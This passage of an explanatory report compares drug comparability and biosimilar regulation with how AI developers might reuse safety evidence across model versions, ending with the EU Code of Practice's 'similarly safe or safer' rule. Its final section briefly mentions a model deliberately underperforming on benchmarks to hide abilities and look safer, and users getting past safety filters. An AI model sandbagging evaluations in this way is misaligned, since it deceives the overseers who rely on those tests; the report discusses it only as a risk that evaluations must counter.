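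Even with a fixed reference, each version still needs to be compared with the previous one. If one version is 9% above the original and the next is 9% below it, both are within 10% of the original, but a patient who switches from the first to the second experiences a fall of about 17%.

### Keeping the old model runnable

The equivalent for AI is to keep the reference version runnable and test every successor against it. This is easier than preserving a protein because weights do not degrade. A developer that also preserves the system prompt, safeguards and serving set-up can run the same model version years later.

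Saved transcripts are a poor substitute for running the reference version, because they record only its answers to old questions. When evaluators discover a new kind of misbehaviour, they usually need new tests to find out whether the reference version did it too. They may also want to give both versions the questions that people ask today. Running the two side by side also lets the same AI judge grade both sets of answers. If the developer has replaced the judge, a difference between old and new scores may come from the judge and not from the model.

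The reference should move only when there is new evidence about outcomes. Suppose a developer closely monitors version 1 for a year, then releases versions 2, 3 and 4 in quick succession. Each is allowed up to 20% more of some harmful behaviour than the last, so version 4 could have about 1.7 times as much as version 1. Version 4 can become the new reference once the developer has monitored it thoroughly enough to know what harm it does. Until then, carrying over evidence from version 1 depends on comparing version 4 directly with version 1.

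Samsung Bioepis discovered the change in Herceptin because it could buy the old lots and keep testing new ones for years. With an AI model, usually only the developer can compare old and new versions, because customers lose access to a version when the developer withdraws it. A developer could deposit the old version with an outside evaluator, or agree to run tests on it on request.

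## Changed products that needed evidence of their own

Herceptin's weaker lots were sold under the original product's FDA approval. In 2008 FDA was much stricter with another biologic, the enzyme alglucosidase alfa. Its manufacturer, Genzyme, wanted to make it in a larger tank. FDA found that the sugars on the molecule differed from those on the original, and decided that the version from the larger tank was a separate product that needed its own application.

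### A larger tank for a Pompe disease drug

People with Pompe disease lack an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a form of stored sugar, so it builds up in their muscles. According to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2007) by PMDA, the Japanese drug regulator, almost all infants with the most severe form die of heart or breathing failure within a year of birth. Adults weaken more gradually. Alglucosidase alfa, sold as Myozyme, replaces the missing enzyme.

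The enzyme has to reach the lysosome, the compartment where a cell breaks down glycogen, and it needs a particular sugar structure to get there. The mature form is more active but lacks this structure, so Genzyme developed the precursor, which it would have rejected if it had chosen by laboratory activity alone.

Genzyme first grew the cells in tanks of 30 and 60 litres, then 160 litres, and later 2,000. At 2,000 litres, the gene the cells carried was intact, and Genzyme still purified the enzyme with the same types of column. PMDA considered the most important change between 160 and 2,000 litres to be a substance that Genzyme added early in the culture.

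FDA approved the 160-litre product in April 2006, based on trials of that product. Genzyme could not make enough at that scale and asked to sell the 2,000-litre product too. On 21 April 2008, Genzyme announced that FDA considered the two different products because their carbohydrate structures differed. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* reports that these carbohydrates help the enzyme enter muscle. FDA did not comment, so the public explanation came from Genzyme, which believed both versions were safe and effective.

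European regulators had also authorised Myozyme in spring 2006, but only when Genzyme made it at the 2,000-litre scale, according to BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008). They later allowed a move to 4,000 litres because physical and chemical tests showed the product was comparable to the approved one. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) confirms that this approval covered patients of every age.

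Genzyme's chief executive complained that FDA was "clearly more conservative" than its European and Japanese counterparts. Lincoln Tsang, who chaired a regulatory committee at the UK BioIndustry Association, was less sure. He told Chemistry World that the three regulators shared technical guidelines, and that even assessors within one agency could reach different conclusions from the same kind of data. Such disagreement is plausible because Q5E requires assessors to judge whether a difference could harm patients, and for a new enzyme they may have little evidence to decide.

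### The cost to patients

American patients were already short of the drug. In May 2007, Genzyme and FDA had set up a programme that gave severely affected adults the 2,000-litre product free and kept the 160-litre product for infants and children. After FDA's decision, Genzyme closed the programme to new patients. Genzyme's *US Myozyme Manufacturing Update* (2008) puts enrolment at 138 adults, and about 900 patients worldwide were taking the same product. Technology Networks' *FDA advisory panel to discuss Genzyme's Myozyme BLA on Tuesday* reports that between 50 and 100 American patients were waiting for treatment by October.

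A treatment can be worth offering to a very sick patient even if trials of another version don't establish how well it works. So FDA did not contradict itself by letting adults take a product that it would not accept as comparable.

Genzyme had already tested the 2,000-litre product against a placebo in 90 juveniles and adults. Kammerman (2008), an FDA statistician, explained to the agency's advisers in *Statistical Comments* why the result was hard to interpret. By their last visit, the 60 treated patients could walk an average of 25 metres further in six minutes than at the start, while the 30 on placebo had lost 3 metres. A conventional analysis found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.035). But Genzyme had used an algorithm to keep the two groups balanced, and Kammerman thought the test should account for this. When Genzyme reran the algorithm 10,000 times to see how often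 chance would produce such a result, the p-value rose to 0.06. The drug's effect on breathing was clear by either method, but the trial plan allowed that result to count only if the walking result was significant.

An FDA advisory panel voted 16 to 1 that Genzyme had shown Myozyme 2000 L to be safe and effective, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs Myozyme 2000 L* (2008). FDA still did not approve it. BioPharm International's *Genzyme's Scale Issues Lumizyme Still Not Resolved* reports that Genzyme also had to resolve problems raised in a warning letter, so comparability doesn't explain the whole delay.

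By November 2009, Genzyme had stopped making the 2,000-litre product at its American plant and was moving patients worldwide to a 4,000-litre version from Belgium (Genzyme, 2009). FDA approved this version in 2010 under the name Lumizyme. Genzyme had already abandoned the version it had tested when FDA made its decision, so FDA presumably had to accept a second change of scale to use the trial. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* limited Lumizyme to patients aged eight and over who had the late-onset disease and no thickening of the heart muscle.

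On 1 August 2014, FDA extended Lumizyme's approval to all patients with Pompe disease. It had now concluded that the 160- and 4,000-litre products were biochemically and clinically comparable. It also ended the programme that had restricted who could receive Lumizyme. Healio (2014) reports that the programme was partly meant to guard against rapid disease progression in the youngest children.

A trial directly comparing the two products in infants began in 2012. Genzyme enrolled only four of the planned 24 patients, and only one of them received the 4,000-litre product. It stopped the trial after FDA's decision, and the European Medicines Agency found that no conclusion about comparability was possible. Even the full trial would have been hard to interpret, because American infants received one product and infants elsewhere received the other.

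The 2014 decision does not show that FDA was wrong in 2008, because the earlier decision concerned the 2,000-litre product and FDA had more clinical data by 2014. Nobody knows how infants would have fared if FDA had accepted the larger scale immediately, but its caution left some adults waiting for a drug that patients in about 40 other countries could get.

### When blood levels differ

Production of efalizumab (Raptiva), an antibody for psoriasis, moved to a new site before approval. Material from the new site gave different blood levels of the drug from the material used in earlier trials, and a further trial followed.

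A new source does not always require so much work. *Comparability Considerations and Challenges for Expedited Development Programs for Biological Products* (Schrieber, Putnam and colleagues, 2020) describes dinutuximab, an antibody for a childhood cancer. Its manufacturer changed after the main trial but before approval. In a follow-up comparison, 28 children received both manufacturers' products, one after the other, and researchers measured how much antibody reached the blood over time. The 90% confidence intervals for the ratio between the products were within 0.8 to 1.25, the range for concluding that exposure was comparable.

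If the ratio lies outside that range, the consequences depend on how strongly the drug's effect varies with its concentration. Steven Martin of Pfizer presented a tool for estimating this at the FDA workshop that Schrieber and colleagues report. A common model has the form

$$E(C) = \frac{C}{C + EC_{50}},$$

where $C$ is the concentration in the blood, $E$ is the effect as a share of its maximum, and $EC_{50}$ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. Suppose that a new process lowers the concentration by 30%. If patients previously had ten times the $EC_{50}$, the effect falls from 91% of its maximum to 87.5%, which may not matter. If they had exactly the $EC_{50}$, it falls from 50% to 41%. The manufacturer needs good data from the old product to know which case applies, and drugs that reach the market quickly often lack such data.

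Blood levels also can't show whether a new product will provoke antibodies. Wendy Putnam of Genentech argued at the workshop that a minimally changed product should not differ much in immunogenicity if reactions to the old one were rare and had no effect on patients. That is a reasonable first guess, but it would have given false reassurance about Eprex, where replacing an inactive ingredient could easily have seemed a minimal change.

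### Cell therapies that are meant to change

Genzyme wanted to make more of the same drug, whereas developers of engineered cell therapies often change a product to make it work better. In CAR T-cell therapy, a laboratory takes immune cells from a patient, inserts a gene for a receptor that recognises cancer cells, and returns the cells to the patient. A developer might improve the receptor, add another gene or start with a purer set of cells.

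Friends of Cancer Research's *Accelerating The Development of Engineered Cellular Therapies* proposes a way to use evidence from one version of an engineered cell therapy in developing the next. The contributors came mostly from drug companies, which would save money if regulators accepted the idea. FDA staff reviewed the paper, but it does not represent the FDA's views.

Under the proposal, the developer first works out how its manufacturing process affects the cells' measurable attributes, and how those attributes affect patients. It then estimates how much harm the change might do. If the change has a minor effect on quality alone, a laboratory comparison may be enough. If it could affect safety or efficacy, the developer may need a clinical bridging study, and a high-risk change may call for a larger trial. The acceptable level of risk also depends on how serious the disease is and whether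 patients have other treatments.

The amount of evidence that carries over depends on its type:

| Type of evidence | What the new version might use | Why it might still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Data on the virus that carries the new gene into the cells, and initial estimates of shelf life | The developer uses the same virus or a similar process |
| Gene editing | Records of unintended changes to the cells' DNA | The developer makes the same edits, even if the receptor differs |
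| Animal and laboratory studies | Results that would otherwise require new animal studies | The part of the product under study is the same |
| Clinical safety | The starting dose, known side effects and perhaps a shorter follow-up | The versions are closely related and have similar effects |
| Efficacy | A randomised trial of the old version, supported by a smaller study of the new one | The products are similar and treat the same disease |

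The developer has to say in advance why it expects the versions to be similar and which studies would support that expectation, then check it as new data arrive. This is a sensible safeguard, because a developer may not know how risky a change is until patients have received the new cells.

The proposal is weaker on how to decide whether two versions match. For many attributes, it recommends testing for statistically significant differences from the old version, but a small study may miss a real difference. For example, a trial with 20 patients on each version would usually show no significant difference even if the new version raised the rate of a serious reaction from 10% to 20%.

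Developers of these therapies monitor patients for up to 15 years. The paper also suggests that a related product's record could justify a shorter period. This suggestion needs care because that record can reveal late harms that both versions share, but not a late harm that only the new version causes.

### Yescarta and Tecartus

The paper's best example is a pair of approved therapies, Yescarta and the later Tecartus. Both have the same receptor and are made using the same virus to insert the gene, but the process for making Tecartus adds a step that enriches the white blood cells.

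FDA did not require new studies of toxicity or cancer risk for Tecartus, because the relevant parts were identical to those of Yescarta. The developer had given Yescarta to patients with mantle cell lymphoma, the cancer that Tecartus was meant to treat, so it could use that experience to choose a starting dose and largely skip the usual gradual increase in dose. Both products had similar rates or patterns of two dangerous side effects, an inflammatory reaction and damage to the nervous system, and FDA let them share a programme for managing these risks.

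The developer had to collect other evidence from Tecartus itself. It tested batches, studied their stability, and ran a clinical trial to find out whether the product was safe and effective. Yescarta's record made the trial easier to design but did not replace it.

Liraglutide is sold as Victoza for diabetes and Saxenda for weight loss, and one safety finding carried over from the first product to the second. A dedicated trial had tested Victoza's effect on the heart's electrical rhythm. Blood levels of the drug in people taking Saxenda largely overlapped with those in the trial, so the result could also support Saxenda's approval. The result was not evidence that Saxenda helps people lose weight, which had to be tested in separate trials.

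### Why a better model is a different problem

Companies usually train a new AI model because they want it to behave differently from the last one, whereas a biologic moved to a larger tank is meant to remain the same drug. Only serving changes and compression are normally meant to preserve a model's behaviour. Other changes are usually meant to make the model more capable or less harmful, or to change how it responds to users.

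Comparability is harder to apply when a developer intends the product to change. If a drug manufacturer intended no change, any difference in the new drug is a reason to investigate. In a new AI model, testers may find thousands of differences that the developer wanted, and a harmful one is easier to miss among them. An improvement can also create a risk. If a model becomes better at writing software, users may trust it with larger tasks, so its old record of mistakes would come from easier and less consequential work. Q5E's footnote on improved products reflects the same concern.

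Examining each safety claim separately is a better way to decide which evidence still applies than asking whether the developer intended the change. Genzyme did not intend to alter its enzyme's sugars, but they differed. The developer of Tecartus changed its process on purpose, and much of Yescarta's evidence remained useful. For each claim, the developer can ask what makes it true and whether the change could have affected that.

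Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with a serious crime before they reach the model, and in use it has caught 98% of them (an invented figure). The developer then puts a more capable model behind the same filter. If users send the same kinds of messages, the 98% figure still applies, because the model plays no part in the filtering.

Evidence about the filter doesn't show whether the whole system is as safe. If users make 10,000 such requests, 200 get past the filter. The old model gave useful help in response to 5% of those, or 10 requests. If the new model does so for 40%, it will help with 80. The number of harmful answers would rise eightfold, even though the evidence about the filter was still valid.

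Claims about the model itself are harder to separate in this way. A cell therapy developer can identify the receptor and check that its gene is unchanged. Further training adjusts weights that may affect many of a model's behaviours at once, and the model's developer usually cannot identify the part that produces honesty or caution and check that it stayed the same. For those claims, the developer has to test behaviour, and the tests are least informative about abilities that the old model never had.

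The old record can still help the developer choose those tests. Months of real conversations show what people ask for, how they try to get around safeguards and which failures hurt them. Much of that would remain useful even for a newly pre-trained model, just as Yescarta's record helped in choosing the first dose of Tecartus.

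## Biosimilars: comparability without the original manufacturer's records

The developer of Tecartus could draw on Yescarta's record because it owned both therapies. A company that copies another firm's biologic can read the published trials and buy the drug, but the original cells, records and trial samples belong to a competitor. Because Q5E requires a single manufacturer, regulators approve these copies, called biosimilars, through a separate procedure that relies on much the same inference.

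JD Supra's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development* explains that under American law, a biosimilar must be highly similar to an approved biologic, known as the reference product, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. The company developing a biosimilar has to show that its version matches the reference product, but does not have to prove again that the drug works.

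A biosimilar's developer can only compare its version with lots now on sale, although patients in the original trials may have received lots made twenty years earlier. The developer therefore also relies on the original manufacturer having kept the product comparable ever since, and Herceptin's weaker lots show that this is not guaranteed.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not see the missing records as a fundamental obstacle. Its *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) points out that since the 1990s manufacturers have replaced a drug's cell bank, or even the type of cell that makes it, without new efficacy trials. EMA considers such changes scientifically comparable to developing a biosimilar. The comparison is reasonable for the molecule itself, but a biosimilar maker still has to learn about the drug from the finished product, so it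 tests a lot of that product.

### The evidence, from the laboratory to the clinic

The company first ranks the drug's quality attributes by how much each could affect patients, and writes a plan for comparing them across the two products. EMA generally expects the company to test at least ten lots of the reference product, and has found that 15 to 30 is often best. The company usually tests six or more of its own lots, including every lot made at commercial scale. The two products must have the same amino acid sequence. The sugars attached to the protein may differ slightly, if the company can show the difference is harmless.

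Functional assays then measure what the protein does, such as how tightly it binds to its target or how well it makes immune cells kill other cells. If the copy's biological activity falls outside the reference range, EMA considers approval unlikely. A company usually cannot use results from a less sensitive assay to dismiss a difference found with a more sensitive one.

For antibodies that work partly through ADCC, EMA encourages companies to make experimental samples with widely varying levels of fucose and mannose and measure how ADCC changes. These samples provide the variation that researchers lack with a product as uniform as Humira. The results only show how the sugars relate to ADCC in the laboratory, so researchers still need other evidence to link ADCC to effects in patients.

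The company next gives both products to people and compares the levels of drug in their blood. EMA has seen several cases in which these levels did not match because the products contained different amounts of protein, a difference the companies discovered only later. If the copy's vials held 5% less protein than the label stated and the original's held 5% more, blood levels would be about 10% lower with the copy, even if the molecules were identical.

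The same study usually provides the first comparison of immunogenicity. EMA reports that antibody results from such studies have corresponded well with those from larger trials. But a single dose may not be enough if antibodies cause harm only after months, as they did with Eprex. In that case, EMA may expect repeated doses and a longer study.

Until recently, most biosimilar makers also had to run a comparative efficacy trial, which randomly assigns patients to the copy or the original and compares how well they do. Koblitz (2025), in *The Tests They Are A-Changing*, cites an FDA analysis that put the average cost at $24 million and the usual length at one to three years.

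Such a trial would have to be enormous to detect a small difference. Suppose 45% of patients respond to the original drug and 44% to the copy. A trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would be roughly 90 times the size of the trial Samsung Bioepis ran to test its trastuzumab. By contrast, a laboratory can often detect a 10% difference in binding with a few lots of each product.

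EMA does not accept clinical data as a justification for substantial differences between a copy and the original, so a successful trial could not get such a copy approved as a biosimilar. The trial could change the decision only if it found a difference after the laboratory results had shown the copy to be similar, and its value depended on how often that happened.

### How reference lots set the acceptance range

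Without production records, a biosimilar maker usually infers how much variation is acceptable from the spread of the reference lots. If $\bar{x}$ is their average on some attribute and $s$ their standard deviation, the most common range is

$$\bar{x} \pm k s,$$

where the company chooses the multiplier $k$ and has to justify it. More critical attributes generally get a smaller $k$, and so a narrower range.

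In an invented example, a company buys ten reference lots and measures how strongly each binds to its target, as a percentage of a laboratory standard. The results are 94, 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 106, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 3.3. The range is 90 to 110 with $k=3$ and 93.3 to 106.7 with $k=2$.

Six lots of the copy then measure 103, 104, 105, 105, 106 and 107. All six pass if $k=3$, but the last fails if $k=2$. For the most critical attributes, EMA expects every lot to fall within the range, so the company should have decided in advance what it would do if one lot failed.

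EMA assumes that differences within the range are harmless, even when the copy is higher on average than the original, as it is here. It reasons that the reference product already varies by this much and should perform the same across the range. That is sensible, but the wider range extends down to 90, and none of the lots the company tested was below 94. We can't tell from these data whether patients ever received a lot below 94.

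Ten lots also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.3 to 6.1. With 30 lots and the same estimate, it would run from about 2.7 to 4.5.

Drift in the reference product can make the range much too wide. Suppose the company buys ten more lots after a manufacturing change, and each binds 20 points less strongly than its counterpart in the first group. The 20 lots then average 90, with a standard deviation of 10.8, so with $k=3$ the range runs from about 58 to 122. A copy that measured 60 would pass, although the weakest reference lot measured 74. EMA advises companies to keep buying lots over time because the reference may drift, but someone also has to notice that the results form two groups and decide which one to match.

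The two products may also diverge after approval. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026) reports that FDA now applies Q5E's principles to later changes in biosimilars. If each company compared its new product only with its own earlier version, both could miss growing differences between the biosimilar and the original.

### From one disease to others

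Many biologics treat several diseases, but a biosimilar maker rarely tests its product in all of them. US law requires evidence of safety, purity and potency in "one or more appropriate conditions of use", according to FDA's notice about *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025). Regulators may then approve the biosimilar for the original's other uses, which is called extrapolation.

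Samsung Bioepis ran its trastuzumab trial only in breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs, but doctors also use the drug to treat some stomach cancers and breast cancer that has spread. The argument for extending the result to these uses is that the drug attaches to HER2 in each case, so a matching copy should do the same.

A trial in one disease is weaker evidence about another if the drug works differently in the two. Suppose an antibody relieves arthritis by binding a signalling protein, but treats a bowel disease partly by killing the cells that carry that protein, through antibody-dependent cellular cytotoxicity (ADCC). A copy with weak ADCC could do well in an arthritis trial and still work less well in the bowel disease. A good ADCC test would be more informative about the copy's effect in the bowel disease than the arthritis trial.

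Extrapolation therefore depends mostly on laboratory tests and knowledge of how the drug works. Even when regulators required an efficacy trial, it gave direct evidence about only one disease, or occasionally a few, and they were already approving the other uses without trials in those diseases.

### The move away from efficacy trials

FDA came to its present view gradually. According to Citeline's *US FDA Unlikely To Issue Broad Biosimilar Guidance*, Sarah Yim, who leads the agency's biosimilars office, once had to work hard to convince colleagues to drop the trial requirement even for insulin. In October 2025, FDA published draft guidance proposing to drop these trials for most biosimilars. It has apparently not issued a final version, and the draft binds neither the agency nor companies. But in March 2026 FDA withdrew its main guidance from 2015, which had called for a trial if other evidence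 left any doubt about clinically meaningful differences. Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026) reports that the agency also proposed to cut back some studies of drug levels in the blood.

EMA adopted the final version of its reflection paper on 16 March 2026. EMA's draft (2025) had suggested that trials might be unnecessary "in certain cases", but in the final version EMA expects the new approach to suit the majority of biosimilars. One practical motive given in the draft was that more of the drugs now losing market protection treat small groups of patients or form part of complicated combinations of treatments, which makes comparative trials difficult.

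The two agencies set similar conditions:

| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, October 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
| What scientists must understand | How quality attributes generally relate to efficacy | How the drug acts in the body |
| What laboratories must measure | A highly purified protein from cells descended from a single cell, including the attributes that affect efficacy | The structure and function in detail, using several methods |
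| Studies still needed in people | Blood levels and immunogenicity | Blood levels, usually with data on safety and immunogenicity |
| Where a trial may still be needed | Drugs that act locally, such as eye injections | Poorly understood or poorly characterised drugs, and some that act locally |

EMA also requires a validated manufacturing process and a comparison plan made in advance. FDA's draft leaves more to judgement, and National Law Review notes that it has no "bright lines" for deciding when a company still needs a trial.

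Companies are already using the new route. Legal 500's *FDA Accepts Formycon And Zydus' Proposed Pembrolizumab Biosimilar For Review* (2026) describes a copy of the cancer antibody Keytruda that FDA accepted for review in October 2026 without an efficacy trial. FDA had agreed in February 2025, before it published the draft, that the trial could be skipped. *Regulatory Changes Boost Biosimilars Development* (2026), from the law firm Bennett Jones, surveyed 202 submissions and approvals in Canada, the United States and Europe and found that more companies were applying without new efficacy trials. It is too early to tell from these products whether patients do as well on them as on the originals.

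### Who supports the change and who objects

FDA received 23 comments on its draft. Eglovitch (2026), in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*, reports that biosimilar makers broadly welcomed it. Samsung Bioepis called the efficacy trial a "blunt instrument", and Sandoz said that several studies by regulators and companies had found laboratory and blood-level data sufficient. Both companies would save money by skipping the trial, but they and their trade groups have a good case about its sensitivity.

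PhRMA, which represents the companies that develop original drugs, wants FDA to keep recommending trials for new and complicated products, such as antibodies that bind several targets and antibodies that carry a toxic drug to a cancer cell. It argues that FDA's experience comes from a limited set of proteins, mainly well-characterised antibodies and fusion proteins, and may not apply to these newer types. PhRMA's members would benefit from slower competition, but the objection is sound, because a test that has predicted outcomes for one class of drug may miss something important about another.

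The agencies' conditions already address part of this objection, because a drug with a poorly understood mechanism would not qualify. The Biosimilars Council, a trade group, would go further and require a trial only if the trial could answer an outstanding scientific question. The remaining disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof for new classes of drug. PhRMA would require a trial until experience shows that it is unnecessary, while the biosimilar makers would require regulators to identify a reason for one. PhRMA's position seems safer for the first few copies in a new class, since otherwise nobody would collect the experience needed to judge whether trials are necessary.

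Companies still have to study blood levels and immunogenicity in people, so *Biosimilars* (2025), an article in GaBI Journal, overstates the change in its broader objection that FDA is moving from "analytics-plus to analytics-only". But the remaining studies are often short, and a short study of blood levels would probably have missed the neutralising antibodies found in the trial of HX575, the near-copy of Eprex.

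### The record that made the change possible

When FDA issued its guidance in 2015, it had approved one biosimilar. FDA's commissioner has since counted 76 approvals over ten years, according to Paragon Institute's *Platinum Standard Science* (2025). For many biosimilars, regulators had both a detailed laboratory comparison with the original product and a trial comparing the two, so they could check whether the laboratory results had predicted the trial results. EMA concludes from several reviews of this experience that the trials generally added no pivotal information.

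Regulators have this record because they did not at first trust the laboratory comparison alone. A manufacturer that changed its own process could often skip the clinical trial if the products matched, so nobody learned directly whether the match had predicted the outcome. Biosimilar makers had to run the trial even when their product matched the original. Their results are therefore better evidence that measured attributes predict outcomes, the second step of the inference, than decades of manufacturing changes without obvious problems.

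Even if all 76 biosimilars had gone through such trials and none had contradicted the laboratory results, the 95% upper limit on the rate of contradictions would be about 4%. Several are copies of the same drug, so they provide less evidence than 76 independent cases would. Companies also tend to abandon copies that fail in the laboratory, which leaves few cases that could show how large a difference must be to harm patients. And the trials were too small to test whether laboratory results predict rare harms.

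No such record exists for AI models. To build one, developers would need to compare the behaviour of many pairs of versions before release and then measure harm in use. They would need to measure harm even when the first comparison found no difference, because those pairs would show whether a match can be trusted. Developers have little commercial reason to study these pairs carefully. Presumably for the same reason, biosimilar makers ran so many trials only when regulators demanded them.

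Williams and colleagues made a start by comparing forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour in four OpenAI releases. However, they measured the models' behaviour but not its effects on people. Four releases also provide only three successive pairs. At that pace, a single developer would need more than a decade to collect 76 pairs, and by then the earliest would describe models very different from those in use. Several developers would have to pool their results, using the same tests and the same definitions of harm.

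## The EU Code of Practice and "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union lets AI developers do less for a new general-purpose model if they can show that it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, even though AI has no record like the one for biosimilars. The rule is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

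### Whom the Code covers

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely and damage public health, safety or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments through which a company can meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

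Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act applies to them either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta does not appear on the list. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so companies that sign and follow it can do so more easily than those that must find another way. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

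### Choosing a safe reference model

To use the rule, a developer needs a reference version, which Samwald and colleagues call a safe reference model. They define it separately for each systemic risk, so a model might serve as the reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

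Appendix 2 of the chapter sets three conditions for a safe reference model:

1. The model came onto the market before 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report explaining why.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a company's own models. It also presumes it for another company's model if the first company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
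3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models means that a reference version may never have been assessed under the Code. This was presumably a practical concession, because no model had been assessed under the Code when it was published. The exception should matter less over time because, as explained below, a new model can score no higher than its reference on certain tests. A model from early 2025 can therefore serve as the reference only for new models that are about as capable or less capable.

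More importantly, the Code doesn't require the reference version to have a record of use. A model released last week qualifies as easily as one that millions of people have used for a year. Experience from use counts only under the third condition, where it can disqualify the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written by a research organisation that tests AI models, explicitly applies that condition to monitoring data and serious incident reports.

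The reference product in a biologics comparison is valuable because doctors know what happened to the patients who took it. Under Appendix 2, by contrast, the developer mostly carries over an earlier risk assessment, which is a prediction.

This is defensible for catastrophic risks, because we can learn little about them from a clean record. If a model would contribute to a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, the chance of seeing none in its first year is $e^{-1/50}$, or 98%, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the risk is lower than that. Records of near misses and failed attempts would be more informative, especially for manipulation, which may leave traces in ordinary conversations.

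The reference model's risks also have to be acceptable in themselves, not merely typical of the market. A competitor's dangerous model would therefore be a poor reference, even if the developer had full access to it. Some companies' safety policies contain marginal-risk clauses, under which a developer might change its safety approach because competitors have released capable but potentially unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances.

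### What the new model has to show

Once it has a reference, the developer must show three things about the new model, again for each risk separately:

1. After a fresh search for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
2. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
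3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

The search for new scenarios can reveal a change that benchmarks miss. For example, a developer might give a model permission to run programs on other computers. This would not raise the model's score on a test of hacking knowledge, but the model could now carry out an attack that it could previously only describe.

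"Light-weight" describes only the benchmarks, which must still be at least state of the art. The developer must run them under the same measure that governs its main evaluations, which requires serious efforts to bring out everything the model can do and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. These efforts are essential because a model that hid its abilities would score lower and so look safer.

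The benchmark condition suits tests on which a high score indicates danger, such as a test of virology knowledge. It makes no sense for a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because a lower score on that test indicates more danger. Changes in a model's tendencies therefore fall mainly under the third condition, which covers only differences that the developer knows about or has reason to suspect.

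Some tolerance for error is necessary, because almost no equally capable model would qualify without it. If a developer compared two equally capable models on five independent benchmarks, chance alone would put the new model ahead on at least one about 97% of the time.

But the developer must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. This margin works against the tolerance, because it makes it harder for a new model to qualify. If the reference model scores 60% and the measurement error is 4 percentage points, one developer might accept a new model that scores 61%, considering the difference negligible, while another might insist on 56% or less. Appendix 2 does not give numbers that would settle which threshold to use, and it does not require the developer to choose its margin before seeing the results.

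Smaller, cheaper models are the most likely to qualify. In a hypothetical comparison, a developer's small new model scores 41% on hacking tests and 62% on virology tests, while its older flagship scores 55% and 57%. The small model could qualify for cyberattacks but probably not for biological weapons. A new flagship would usually fail on both, since developers train each flagship to be more capable than the last. The rule therefore helps little when one flagship replaces another, which is when people most want to know whether the old evidence still applies.

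### What the status waives

A developer whose model qualifies can skip four things:

| Normal requirement | What the developer may skip | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Arranging for qualified outsiders to test the model | Only for risks on which the model qualifies |
| Access for outside evaluators after release | Free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Only for risks on which the model qualifies |
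| A new Model Report every six months, for the developer's most capable models | The regular update | The model must qualify on every risk the developer has identified |
| Public summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk | The summary of this model's report, and the summary of the company's safety framework | For the framework, all the company's models must qualify |

In the invented case, outside evaluators would still have to test the small model for biological risks, and the exemption from six-monthly updates would not apply.

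All other requirements still apply. Before release, the developer must identify the risks, run its own evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must take safety and security measures and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its claim that the model is similarly safe. After release, it must monitor the model and report serious incidents. If something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must update the report without waiting for the next scheduled update.

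Qualifying therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. The developer decides for itself that its model qualifies, whereas in biologics comparability a regulator judges the manufacturer's evidence. The AI Office receives the developer's reasoning by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith.

The case for the waiver is reasonable. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code makes a separate exception for developers who look for one and fail, and evaluating a small model that can do nothing its predecessor could not would waste their time. But outside evaluators are useful largely because they notice things the developer has missed, and the developer obtains the waiver partly by declaring that it knows of no dangerous difference. A short external check of that declaration would take much less time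 than a full evaluation and would address the weakest part of the arrangement.

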